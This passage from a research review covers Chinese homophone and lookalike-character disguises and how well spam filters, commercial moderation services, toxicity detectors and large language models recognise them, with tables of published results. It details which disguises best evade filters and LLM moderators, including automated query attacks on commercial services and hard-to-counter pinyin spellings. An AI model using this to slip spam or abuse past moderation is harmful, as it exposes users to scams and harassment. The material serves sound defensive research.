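| Argot | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ChnSentiCorp sentiment texts | 90.4% | 19% |
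| Argot | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Ctrip hotel reviews | 96.8% | 10% |
| Four kinds combined, no filter | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | shopping reviews | 96.0% | 41% |
| Four kinds combined, filter | Liu and colleagues, 2023 | shopping reviews | 87.5% | 32% |
| Four kinds combined | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | shopping reviews | 59.1% | 18% |

The last three rows suggest that the limit on changes accounts for much of the difference. The 2025 tests probably limited how much of a text an attack could change, since all the attacks changed similar shares. An attack that needs to change 40% of a review will fail under a 20% limit, even with the same candidates and search.

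Text length also affects the results. In the 2024 tests on BERT, the sound-and-shape attack changed 27% of the characters in JD reviews but only 7% in Ctrip reviews. Based on average lengths, that is about 11 characters per JD review and 10 per Ctrip review. The same number of changes therefore produces a higher perturbation rate in a shorter text. Short texts also give an attack fewer words to change, which may help explain the 44.2% success rate on news in the 2025 tests, where the texts averaged about nine words.

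How often an attack succeeds also depends on the classifier. Two BERT models can have different training data, and one may rely more heavily than the other on a few strongly predictive words. The choice of labels matters too, because a small change is enough to get an article near the border between two topics misclassified.

The range of permitted replacements can affect the success rate more than all of these factors. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Chinese BERT Classifiers* (2020) reports a 100% success rate on news after changing fewer than two tokens per text on average. That attack used the victim model's internals, and its replacements did not have to sound like the original characters. Homophone attacks have lower success rates partly because readers must still be able to work out the original word.

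### What sound achieves by itself

The highest published success rates come from mixed attacks, so they don't measure how often homophones work on their own. The next table includes only tests of attacks that used sound alone.

| Test | Victim model | Texts | Success rate | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argot, sound only | character-based CNN | reviews | 70.1% | not stated |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023, no filter | BERT | shopping reviews | 74.1% | 54.7% of words |
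| Liu and colleagues, 2023, filter | BERT | shopping reviews | 49.6% | 38.2% of words |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | BERT | shopping reviews | 34.1% | 17.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | BERT | hotel reviews | 41.0% | 16.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | BERT | news | 17.4% | 19.8% |

The table leaves out the 86.2% rate on news from 2023 because of the examples that do not sound alike, and WordHandling because the reruns give accuracy rather than success rates.

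In the three results for shopping reviews, attacks that changed more of the text succeeded more often. Replacing about a sixth of the text with homophones alone fooled BERT on roughly a third of shopping reviews and two fifths of hotel reviews. In the same 2025 tests, the full method succeeded almost twice as often as homophones alone on shopping reviews and two and a half times as often on news.

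Adding the pinyin ending to each homophone raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, but it reduced the share of the text that the attack changed, from 17.5% to 14.5% for shopping reviews and from 16.1% to 11.3% for hotel reviews. The Latin letters seem to make each replacement more disruptive to the classifier, so the attack can change less of the text.

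## What happens to spam filters and commercial moderation services?

A spam advertisement has to get only a few key words past a filter. In the example that introduces RoChBert, Zhang and colleagues disguise the words for what is on offer and how to get in touch. They replace 博彩 ("gambling") with 菠菜 ("spinach"), and 微 (wēi, "tiny") with 薇 (wēi, a kind of fern), which sounds the same and contains 微. The character 微 begins 微信 (Wēixìn), the Chinese name of the messaging app WeChat.

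*Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) notes that spammers usually alter only a message's most sensitive words, because they can't make it too confusing. The rest of the advertisement can be ordinary Chinese that also appears in harmless messages, so a filter depends heavily on the same few words that readers need to understand the advertisement. Spam can still work when some readers don't understand it, as long as others reply.

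Real spam often mixes sound and shape. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, reproduce an advertisement from WeChat in which 加我微信 (jiā wǒ Wēixìn, "add me on WeChat") became 茄莪薇芯. All four replacements have the same component at the top, but they resemble the originals in different ways:

| Original | Replacement | Sound | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 加 (jiā) | 茄 (usually qié) | matches only in a rarer reading, jiā | contains 加 |
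| 我 (wǒ) | 莪 (é) | different | contains 我 |
| 微 (wēi) | 薇 (wēi) | same | contains 微 |
| 信 (xìn) | 芯 (usually xīn) | differs in tone | different |

Tone-free matching on the usual readings would recover the name of the app but not "add me".

### StoneSkipping and disguises that a filter has never seen

Jiang and colleagues' filter, StoneSkipping, starts from a network of 25,949 characters. Links join characters with similar pinyin, strokes or components. Each character has 297 links on average, about 58 of them based on sound. A program takes random walks through the network and gives similar vectors to characters that appear on the same walks. The vectors for 薇 and 微 can therefore be close even if 薇 never appears in the training messages.

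The filter then mixes each character's network vector g with a vector t learned from ordinary text. For each position i in the vectors, it computes

nᵢ = pᵢtᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)gᵢ,

where pᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the character. Further layers process the mixed vectors in order, so the filter can also use the surrounding text.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on two collections in which about half the texts were spam. One had 97,780 text messages, where the spam was mostly false advertising and scams. The other had 74,598 product reviews, where the spam was mostly abuse. They used half of each collection for training and half for testing, and only the test half contained altered characters.

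The table gives accuracy and the F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are spam) and recall (the share of spam the filter flags).

| Method | Messages: accuracy | Messages: F1 | Messages: recall | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: F1 | Reviews: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text vectors only (skip-gram) | 80.7% | 0.765 | 64% | 69.3% | 0.560 | 42% |
| Spelling correction (Pycorrector) | 78.2% | 0.727 | 59% | 68.8% | 0.549 | 41% |
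| Network vectors only (metapath2vec) | 83.8% | 0.807 | 69% | 79.0% | 0.740 | 64% |
| StoneSkipping | 85.1% | 0.832 | 76% | 85.4% | 0.822 | 73% |

The recall columns follow from the other figures, assuming that F1 refers to the spam class. If a filter makes E errors in total and catches T spam texts, then

F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so T = F1 × E / [2(1 − F1)].

With text vectors only, the review filter made about 11,450 errors and caught about 7,290 of 17,299 spam reviews, or 42%. StoneSkipping caught 73%.

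Jiang and colleagues give no scores for the unaltered texts, so their results do not show how much spam the filters would have missed anyway. Their results also don't separate the effects of sound and shape, because they ran metapath2vec on sound links alone, on each kind of shape link alone, and on a combination, but published only the best scores.

### Spam comments on Taobao

Two years later, *Enhancing Model Robustness by Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge into Semantic Representation* (2021) gave a rough before-and-after comparison. The researchers trained filters using 50,000 spam advertisements and 50,000 normal comments from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. They then gathered 1,000 more advertisements that real spammers had disguised.

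Their defence, AdvGraph, also uses a network of similar characters. It links two characters by sound if their pinyin is the same or becomes the same after removing one letter, as with ying and yin. It also links each character to the ten that look most like it. The network can connect characters indirectly, which helps with 崴, a common stand-in for 微 in spam. 崴 is usually read wǎi ("to sprain"), so a program that ignores its rarer reading, wēi, would find no direct match.

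| Filter | Accuracy, ordinary comments | Disguised advertisements caught | Success rate of an automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 92.8% | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| CNN with spelling correction | 92.0% | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| CNN with AdvGraph | 92.8% | 91.6% | 42.1% |
| LSTM | 89.3% | 61.8% | 75.7% |
| LSTM with spelling correction | 88.6% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| LSTM with AdvGraph | 91.4% | 89.8% | 39.2% |

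The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because the ordinary set includes normal comments as well as spam, while the disguised set contains only spam. Even so, the drop from 93% to 63% is large, and AdvGraph recovered nearly all of the loss.

The last column shows a harder test, in which the attack could query the filter and its defence together and change up to four words in a text of about 40 characters. Spelling correction had helped against the spammers' disguises but barely helped here, because the attack could search for substitutions that the corrector failed to undo. AdvGraph roughly halved the attack's success rate. The scores again combine substitutions based on sound and on shape.

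### How TextShield works

TextShield, from 2020, adds a correction step before classification. Li and colleagues treated correction as translation from disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. For each task, they trained a translation model on 2 million pairs of texts, with a program producing the disguised versions. Given a disguised text x′, the model looks for the text z = z₁z₂…zₙ with the highest probability

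P(z | x′) = P(z₁ | x′) × P(z₂ | z₁, x′) × … × P(zₙ | z₁…zₙ₋₁, x′).

The classifier then gives each character three vectors. The first represents its meaning, learned from the characters that usually surround it. The second represents its shape, which a small network extracts from a 24-by-24-pixel picture of the character, and the third represents its pinyin. If the correction step leaves 涩情 (sèqíng, literally "astringent feeling") unchanged, the classifier still receives the pinyin of 色情 (sèqíng, "pornography").

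Li and colleagues combined the vectors for meaning, shape and sound in two ways. One version joins them at the start and passes them through a single network. The other processes each separately and joins the results later. Neither version was consistently better.

The researchers built separate classifiers for abuse and pornography, using comments from Weibo, Taobao and other platforms. Each task had 10,000 harmful and 10,000 normal texts, averaging about 40 characters. Annotators confirmed that none contained disguised words. Another 2,000 harmful texts per task contained at least one word that a user had disguised.

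### Texts that users disguised themselves

On ordinary text, the undefended CNN was 88% accurate for abuse and 90% for pornography. When users had disguised harmful texts, it caught little more than half of them at best, and often less than half. The table shows the share that each version caught. For versions that include shape and sound, the figures are for separate processing.

| CNN version | Abuse, one change | Abuse, over three changes | Pornography, one change | Pornography, over three changes |
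|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.8% | 45.8% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| Pycorrector | 49.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Shape and sound vectors | 71.4% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| TextShield's correction step | 85.7% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Correction plus shape and sound | 92.2% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 91.5% |

Abusive texts with more than three changes were only slightly harder to catch than those with one, presumably because disguising more words after the most telling one adds little.

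The undefended classifier might have missed some of these texts even without the disguise. Li and colleagues restored the original words by hand, but they used the restored texts only to evaluate the correction step and did not report how well the classifiers performed on them.

The correction step reduced the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct text) from 29% to 12% on abusive texts and from 34% to 20% on pornographic ones. Pycorrector slightly increased the rate because it introduced new errors.

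The correction results are among the few in the study that separate sound from other changes. The correction step fixed more than 60% of inserted symbols, but under 20% of same-sound replacements in abusive texts and under 30% in pornographic ones. Homophones are harder to correct because each may have dozens of possible originals, whereas an inserted symbol only needs to be deleted. The classifier could still label many texts with uncorrected homophones correctly, either because the model had corrected another word or because the classifier used the sound vectors.

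Users in this sample disguised words most often by inserting symbols or writing them in pinyin, and less often by using homophone characters. Li and colleagues show the proportions only in a chart.

### An automated attack on four commercial services

The researchers then adapted TextBugger, a greedy attack designed for English. The adapted version could insert a symbol, write a word in pinyin, split a character into its parts, use a traditional character, or replace a character with one that looks similar or sounds the same. It could change at most four words per text.

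They ran it against the text moderation services of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, which all claimed to handle variations in sound and shape. The last row shows the TextShield version of the CNN.

| Service | Abuse: accuracy before | Abuse: attack success | Abuse: words changed | Pornography: accuracy before | Pornography: attack success | Pornography: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
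| Alibaba GreenNet | 77.8% | 86.8% | 1.34 | 86.9% | 88.4% | 1.71 |
| Baidu TextCensoring | 76.3% | 93.8% | 1.36 | 89.2% | 89.7% | 1.88 |
| Huawei Moderation | 70.4% | 88.8% | 1.34 | 71.0% | 81.4% | 1.67 |
| Netease Yidun | 80.5% | 90.3% | 1.38 | 82.3% | 81.8% | 1.90 |
| TextShield | 88.0% | 21.9% | 1.93 | 89.0% | 23.6% | 2.03 |

The attack fooled every service more than 80% of the time while changing fewer than two words on average. It needed 33 to 51 queries per text, far fewer than the thousands that the best population search used on news. However, it relied on the confidence scores that the services returned, which ordinary users of a platform usually don't see.

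These rates combine all six kinds of change, so they do not show how the services handled homophones alone. Charts for the researchers' own classifiers suggest that pinyin was especially effective. The forms that were hardest to counter included pinyin with a full stop inside a syllable or a capital letter at the start, such as "bo ca.i" or "Bo cai" for 博彩. A program can generate an almost endless number of such spellings, and the correction model's training data included only some of them.

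The comparison with the commercial services gives TextShield an advantage. Li and colleagues trained it on the same collection that supplied the test texts, and its correction step on the same kinds of change that the attack used. The commercial services had to handle text from many customers. Several of the researchers worked at Alibaba, and they were adding TextShield to its service at the time. The attack's high success rates against the commercial services are more convincing than the size of TextShield's lead over them.

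TextShield did even better when the attacker couldn't query it. Texts prepared against the undefended CNN fooled the TextShield version about 9% of the time, compared with 22% to 24% when the attacker could test each change on TextShield itself.

### BERT models trained to expect disguise

By 2022, researchers were trying to build the same protection into BERT. In *RoCBert*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained a model from scratch with vectors for meaning, shape and sound. During training, a program disguised about 15% of the characters in each sentence, the highest rate that did not hurt reading in their manual checks. Training moved each sentence's vector closer to that of its disguised copy and further from those of other sentences.

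RoCBert withstood automated attacks better than a standard Chinese BERT. When Argot could change up to 20% of a text, RoCBert kept 68% accuracy on sentiment classification, compared with 47% for the standard model.

RoCBert had only a small advantage on text disguised by people. Su and colleagues collected 2,000 harmful inputs from an online chat platform, 90% of them disguised, and added 2,000 harmless ones. RoCBert was 87.1% accurate, and the next best model of the same size was 85.9% accurate. The test set was a tenth of the texts, so the difference is about five texts out of 400.

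All the models had been trained on disguised examples from the same platform, which probably explains why even standard BERT reached 85%. TextShield's undefended classifiers had been trained only on ordinary text. A filter's training data may therefore matter more than special vectors for sound.

Su and colleagues also removed the sound and shape vectors in turn, using smaller training runs and a news task. Under Argot's attack, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 42.1% without the sound vectors and to 41.9% without the shape vectors, so both helped about equally. The test did not measure the effects of the attacker's sound and shape substitutions separately.

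RoChBert protects an existing BERT model instead of training a new one. It uses a network of similar characters and trains the model on disguised texts, including the intermediate versions an attack produces before the label changes. In one test, it cut the success rate of a TextBugger attack on news from 43% to 9%, counting only attacks that changed at most 20% of the characters.

RoChBert also helped against an attack that it had not trained on, cutting the attack's success rate on sentiment from 68% to 28%. But that attack used the same kinds of similar-looking and similar-sounding replacements as the training examples, and differed only in how it chose among them. Although Zhang and colleagues introduce RoChBert with a gambling advertisement, they did not test it on spam or on text that people had disguised.

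### Commercial services in 2026

The products in the 2020 results have probably changed a great deal since. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the test with homophones alone, or measured how current commercial services handle disguised Chinese spam. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) isolates changes to character shape, but it tests general-purpose AI models.

The closest recent test used toxic comments. In *Harder to Defend*, Kang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write toxic replies, then trained it further to make them more indirect. Four smaller models disguised the replies with homophones, swapped characters, traditional characters or emoji. The table shows the share of toxic texts that moderation services from Tencent and Baidu labelled safe. COLD is an existing public collection of offensive Chinese text.

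| Texts | Tencent | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| COLD | 64.3% | 75.3% |
| Generated replies | 84.1% | 83.7% |
| Generated replies, more indirect | 90.3% | 90.1% |
| More indirect and disguised | 91.8% | 91.2% |

Disguise raised the share of indirect replies missed by only 1.5 percentage points for Tencent and 1.1 for Baidu. The services already missed about 90% of these replies, so disguise could add at most about ten points, and the small increases don't show that the services had learned to recognise homophones. Kang and colleagues also average the four kinds of disguise, so these figures don't isolate the effect of homophones. A more informative test would start with texts that the services catch and replace only the key words with homophones.

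The high miss rates on COLD also need careful interpretation. An independent check had confirmed that the texts were toxic, but a commercial service may deliberately allow some rude or prejudiced comments that researchers count as toxic. Such disagreement would be less likely with gambling advertisements.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) includes 5,002 disguised posts, among them gambling promotions and spam, that escaped moderation on Chinese platforms until users reported them. The collection contains only posts that got through, so it can't show what share of disguised posts the platforms catch.

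## How well do toxicity detectors and large language models recognise disguised text?

Toxicity detectors flag insults, threats, hate speech and similar abuse. Two public collections test them on sound-based disguises. A program disguised the comments in ToxiCloakCN, by Xiao and colleagues, while users disguised their own in the RedNote collection, by Guo and colleagues. Trained models scored only slightly lower on ToxiCloakCN's disguised comments than on the originals. Seven language models missed between 42% and 58% of the offensive RedNote comments.

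### 4,582 comments in two versions

Xiao and colleagues began with ToxiCN, a collection of labelled Chinese comments on race, gender, LGBTQ+ people and regional origin. They selected 2,293 offensive comments containing a word from a list of swearwords and added 2,289 inoffensive ones, preferring those that also contained a listed word. Their program then replaced about 30% of the characters, and the collection keeps both the plain and the disguised version of every comment.

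Six detectors were tested on both versions. The simplest one flags any comment that contains a listed swearword. COLDetector is a BERT classifier trained on the COLD dataset. Three small open language models were fine-tuned on COLD, while GPT-4o was given only an instruction.

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive comments. With equal numbers of each, random guessing scores about 0.5. The last column gives the share of each detector's lead over random guessing that it lost on disguised text.

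| Detector | Original | Disguised | Fall | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearword list | 0.300 | 0.003 | 0.297 | no lead |
| COLDetector (BERT) | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.043 | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.023 | 12% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.031 | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.022 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.069 | 23% |

The language models' scores come from tests with instructions in Chinese, which worked better than English ones. If a detector makes both kinds of error equally often, macro F1 equals the share of correct labels. In that case, GPT-4o's fall would be like going from 80 correct labels in 100 to 73.

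### Why the word list collapses

Like a platform's keyword filter, the list relies only on exact matches, so one wrong character in each swearword is enough to defeat it.

The collapse is therefore plausible, but the two published scores can't be macro F1. A detector that flags nothing still labels every inoffensive comment correctly, so its F1 is 0.667 for the inoffensive class and 0 for the offensive class, which averages to 0.333. To get a macro F1 of 0.003, a detector would have to label almost every comment wrongly.

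The starting score of 0.300 is also too low. Every offensive comment contained a listed word, so the list should have flagged them all. Even if it had also flagged every inoffensive comment, it would have scored 0.333.

The scores may be F1 for the offensive class alone. If so, 0.003 would mean that the list still caught three or four of the 2,293 offensive comments, assuming no false alarms, but the starting score should have been at least 0.667. The researchers may have used a different list from the one they describe, or made a scoring error.

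A fall almost to zero also means the program must have altered nearly every listed swearword. If it had chosen 30% of the characters at random, it would have left 49% of two-character swearwords (0.7 × 0.7) unchanged.

### Why trained models lose only a few points

Trained models can use the 70% of characters that the program did not change. For example, a racist comment may still name its target, and a disguised swearword may appear next to another insult that is not disguised.

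Their scores were also low before the disguise, which left less room for them to fall. COLDetector started only 0.125 above chance. The way Xiao and colleagues chose the comments probably made the task harder than usual, because swearwords are a poor clue when many inoffensive comments also contain them. On comments about regional origin, the three small language models did poorly with or without the disguise, so the disguise made less difference.

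The fall in macro F1 may also understate how many more offensive comments the models miss, because some of the chosen comments are inoffensive. Disguising a swearword can make a model miss an offensive comment, but it can also stop the model from wrongly flagging an inoffensive one. These effects partly cancel out in macro F1, and Xiao and colleagues do not report them separately.

*SinoGlyphBench* tested 12 language models on text with characters disguised by shape. Accuracy across the models fell by only 5.0 percentage points, from about 50% to 45%. However, the models got 24.3% of their originally correct decisions wrong, a loss of about 12 points, and gained about 7 points on texts they had originally got wrong. ToxiCloakCN's published results give only the net change, so they don't show how many originally correct decisions became wrong.

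Models sometimes miss toxicity in disguised text for reasons that have little to do with the disguise. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the program had replaced 好 (hǎo, "good") with 号 (hào, "number"). GPT-4o restored 好 when it quoted the sentence but still called it a humorous remark about a chocolate egg. The egg's name was a slang insult, which the program had not altered.

### Comments that people disguised

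Guo and colleagues tested the models on 500 RedNote comments, half of them offensive. For each comment, they warned the model that the text might contain homophones, defined "offensive", and asked for a 1 or a 0. The F1 scores here are for the offensive class only.

| Model | Offensive comments missed, of 250 | False alarms, of 250 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 73.4% | 0.672 |
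| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 | 71.8% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 71.8% | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 | 37 | 68.8% | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 16 | 70.4% | 0.615 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 70.6% | 0.597 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 | 21 | 66.8% | 0.559 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that even the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached an F1 of only 0.672. That figure is hard to interpret, because a program that labels every comment offensive would do almost as well. It would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be

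2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

By this measure, five of the seven models did worse than a program that doesn't read the comments. But such a program would be only 50% accurate, compared with 67% to 73% for the models.

Precision and recall are more informative. When o3-mini flagged a comment, it was right 87.7% of the time, but it caught only 54.4% of the offensive comments. GPT-4o had higher precision, at 94.8%, but lower recall, at 43.6%. The models rarely flagged the inoffensive comments, which also contained substitutions, so they were not flagging comments merely for odd spelling.

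The best model depends on how common abuse is. At the rates in this test, if 500 of every 10,000 disguised comments on a platform were offensive, o3-mini would catch 272 of them and wrongly flag 722 harmless comments. GPT-4o would catch 218 and wrongly flag 228. A platform with few human reviewers might prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower F1.

The ranking is uncertain. With 500 comments, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and most of the differences in the table are within that margin.

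A larger limitation is that the collection lacks undisguised versions of the same comments. GPT-4o missed 141 offensive comments, but it might have missed some of them in plain Chinese too. Its six false alarms suggest that it has a high threshold for labelling a comment offensive. Unclear labels are probably a smaller problem, since the three annotators agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.815, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

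### Characters are harder than letters

Guo and colleagues also report F1 scores separately for each form of substitution, but only for models in the Qwen family, which includes QwQ. The table also shows the F1 score from labelling every comment offensive, because the share of offensive comments differs between the forms.

| Form (number of comments) | Label everything offensive | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | QwQ-32B |
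|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters (352) | 0.649 | 0.439 | 0.528 | 0.574 | 0.593 |
| Letters (87) | 0.730 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.891 | 0.842 |
| Numbers (32) | 0.578 | 0.526 | 0.769 | 0.741 | 0.815 |
| Mixed (29) | 0.766 | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.875 | 0.710 |

All four models scored at or near their lowest on characters, where they fell below the simple baseline, but they all beat the baseline on letters. The numbers group has only 13 offensive comments and the mixed group has 18, which is too few for firm conclusions.

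In the earlier TextShield tests, by contrast, pinyin was especially effective against the researchers' own classifiers. Those classifiers were trained only on undisguised text, while a large language model is trained on much of the web, where popular abbreviations for swearwords are common enough that it can learn them as words. Letters also stand out in a Chinese sentence, whereas a homophone character blends in and has its own meaning, which can mislead the model.

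### Reasoning about the wrong question

Guo and colleagues asked five language models to analyse each comment step by step before labelling it, and F1 fell for all five, although writing out their reasoning first often helps language models with difficult problems.

| Model | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 → 157 | 6 → 6 | 0.597 → 0.533 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 → 146 | 16 → 16 | 0.615 → 0.562 |
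| Qwen2.5-7B | 145 → 158 | 21 → 19 | 0.559 → 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 119 → 149 | 37 → 20 | 0.627 → 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 → 132 | 38 → 15 | 0.662 → 0.616 |

The change made GPT-4o and Llama miss more offensive comments without reducing their false alarms. The two larger Qwen models mainly flagged fewer comments, both offensive and harmless. Qwen2.5-72B missed 28 more offensive comments but wrongly flagged 23 fewer harmless ones, so its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

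One comment reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like an insult about someone who has gone crazy. In its step-by-step analysis, GPT-4o described the comment as an ordinary statement and reported finding no homophones with an offensive meaning. Qwen2.5-32B called it a statement of objective fact. Both models had been instructed to reason about whether the comment was offensive, but they relied on its literal meaning and did not work through its pronunciation.

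Reasoning helps models a great deal in recovering the hidden words. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) replaced every character of common four-character idioms with a homophone where possible, and asked models for the original. For example, 人杰地灵 (rén jié dì líng), which praises a place and its people, became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. GPT-4o recovered 62% of the idioms. Two models trained to reason before answering, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, recovered 81% and 98%. The small model Qwen3-8B went from 15% to 56% with its reasoning mode turned on. Human volunteers recovered nearly all of the idioms in a smaller sample.

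The reasoning models tended to write out the pinyin and then look for an idiom that fitted it. When tested on each step separately, GPT-4o gave the correct pinyin for 99.6% of the disguised idioms and identified 94.6% of the idioms from their pinyin. If the two success rates are independent, doing one step after the other would recover about 94% of the idioms, compared with 62% when GPT-4o answered directly.

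Detecting abuse is harder than this exercise, because the idioms come from a limited stock of fixed phrases and the model is told that a homophone is present. In another test, Yue and colleagues gave models sentences with puns. GPT-4o found the punning word 98% of the time but recovered the word behind it only 71% of the time. A moderation model must do both, then decide whether the recovered meaning is offensive.

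The step-by-step results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning in general. On the RedNote comments, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, had the highest F1 scores. QwQ-32B made fewer errors of both kinds than Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer. But Guo and colleagues worded the prompt differently for the reasoning models, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

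### Are human disguises harder?

GPT-4o scored a macro F1 of 0.727 on the disguised comments in ToxiCloakCN and 0.683, calculated from its error counts, on the RedNote comments. The slightly lower score on RedNote fits Guo and colleagues' view that people disguise words more inventively than programs do, but doesn't prove it, because the comments, labels and instructions all differed.

One RedNote comment reads 你跟水一样，开了也是沸物 ("You're like water: even when you boil, you're still boiling stuff"). The last word, 沸物 ("boiling stuff"), is pronounced fèiwù, the same as 废物 ("good-for-nothing"). The writer built the sentence around the pun, so the literal meaning makes some sense. A program that swaps characters in a finished sentence usually produces nonsense, which may help a model detect the disguise.

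Matching one syllable at a time can't generate every substitution people use. A study of online reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), takes its title from one that it would miss. The usual phrase for "not tasty" is 不好吃 (bù hǎo chī). Said quickly, the first two syllables merge into something like bào, which is also the sound of 报 ("newspaper"). A dictionary of single-character homophones would miss the connection because three syllables have become two.

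Some human disguises are easier for models to recognise because thousands of people use the same substitute, so a model can memorise it from its training text. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* cites benchmarks in which language models often relied on memorised patterns instead of working out the substitution. A model cannot rely on memory when a program picks a rare homophone at random. ToxiCloakCN's program also altered about 30% of each comment, while a person may change only one word, leaving the rest as context.

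The RedNote comments may also be unusually difficult because Guo and colleagues collected only comments that were still visible, so any that RedNote's own moderation had already removed are missing. However, the researchers also removed comments that were unclear out of context, which would make the remaining set easier.

### Rewriting disguised insults

Platforms can also use language models to tone down a comment instead of blocking it. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ToxiRewriteCN, a collection of 1,556 toxic texts. Each model had to remove the abuse but keep the writer's anger or frustration. A separate classifier then checked whether the rewritten text was still toxic.

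About 39 of the texts are homophone sentences from ToxiCloakCN. The table gives the share of rewrites that the classifier accepted as non-toxic.

| Model | Plain sentences | Homophone sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.6% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen-Max | 93.0% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 66.7% |
| o1 | 90.5% | 46.2% |

All 17 models in the study did worse on the homophone sentences. The size of the gap is uncertain because each sentence accounts for 2.6 percentage points of a score. GPT-4o produced 32 acceptable rewrites out of 39, which is compatible with a true rate of about 67% to 91%. The plain sentences were also different texts rather than undisguised versions of the homophone sentences.

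The way the texts were selected may have made the homophone sentences easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues kept only texts that Qwen-Max confidently identified as toxic, which would have excluded any disguised text it missed. They also removed severe abuse and sentences whose meaning was no longer clear.

Some of the failures may come from the classifier. OpenAI's o1 removed 89% of the words that annotators had marked as toxic in the homophone sentences, yet the classifier accepted only 46% of its rewrites. o1 may have kept too much of the angry tone, since Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models often wrote emotionally intense versions. Odd homophones may also have remained in the text, because models were instructed to leave harmless parts unchanged. The classifier was trained on toxic homophone sentences and may have learned to associate such spellings with abuse.

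### Newer models

GPT-4o, o3-mini and the other models in these tests are now out of date. No one appears to have published a rerun of ToxiCloakCN or the RedNote test on models released in 2026, and recent studies of related tasks give only indirect evidence of how those models would perform.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, tested models on 1,099 texts in an internet slang that mixes homophones, emoji and visual tricks. In one mild example, 主包 (zhǔbāo) stands for 主播 (zhǔbō, "streamer"). Doubao-Seed-1.8 correctly classified texts as toxic or non-toxic 75.1% of the time, compared with 73.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 69.4% for GPT-5.2 and 65.5% for Qwen3-Max.

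These figures are close to the best accuracy on the RedNote comments, but the texts are different and the toxicity scores don't separate homophones from other tricks. The models also had trouble putting the slang into ordinary Chinese, and the best of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, earned 49% of the available points. As with the puns, the models often recognised a meaning that they could not work out unaided. Doubao-Seed-1.8 chose the right meaning from a list 94% of the time.

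*SinoGlyphBench* tests disguise by shape rather than sound, and it found large differences between current models. When lookalike symbols from other scripts replaced characters throughout a text, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5% of its originally correct decisions and GPT-5.5 kept 66.7%. A warning about possible disguise raised GPT-5.5's figure to 76.8% but left Gemini's almost unchanged. Some of the texts were comments from the RedNote collection, and even their "original" versions contained the users' own homophones. The researchers do not report results for these comments separately.

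Disguising the indirect insults in Kang and colleagues' study changed the miss rates of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by less than three percentage points. All three models missed about two thirds or more of the undisguised insults.

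## Can a detector undo the substitution by matching on sound?

A moderation program can also ignore tone. 菠菜 ("spinach") and 博彩 ("gambling") are both bo cai without tones, so a program with "gambling" on its word list can find the disguised version. But it will also match ordinary mentions of spinach. Ignoring tone gives an attacker many replacements for each banned word, but it also makes the program match many innocent words.

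A program that replaced every sound match would wrongly change 干净 ("clean") to 杠精 ("troll"), turning praise for a clean hotel room into a remark about trolls. C2TU, a method by Ma and colleagues, therefore adds a second step in which a language model checks whether the listed word fits the sentence.

### Why short words cause most false matches

C2TU starts from a network of characters that sound alike. The network for ToxiCloakCN has 3,613 characters and 141,683 links, counting each character's link to itself. On average, each character has at least 39 links, which connect it to about 1.1% of the characters in the network.

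If all characters were equally common, a one-character word on the list would match about 1.1% of the characters in any text. A two-character word would match only if both characters did, which would happen for about one pair in 8,500 (0.011 × 0.011).

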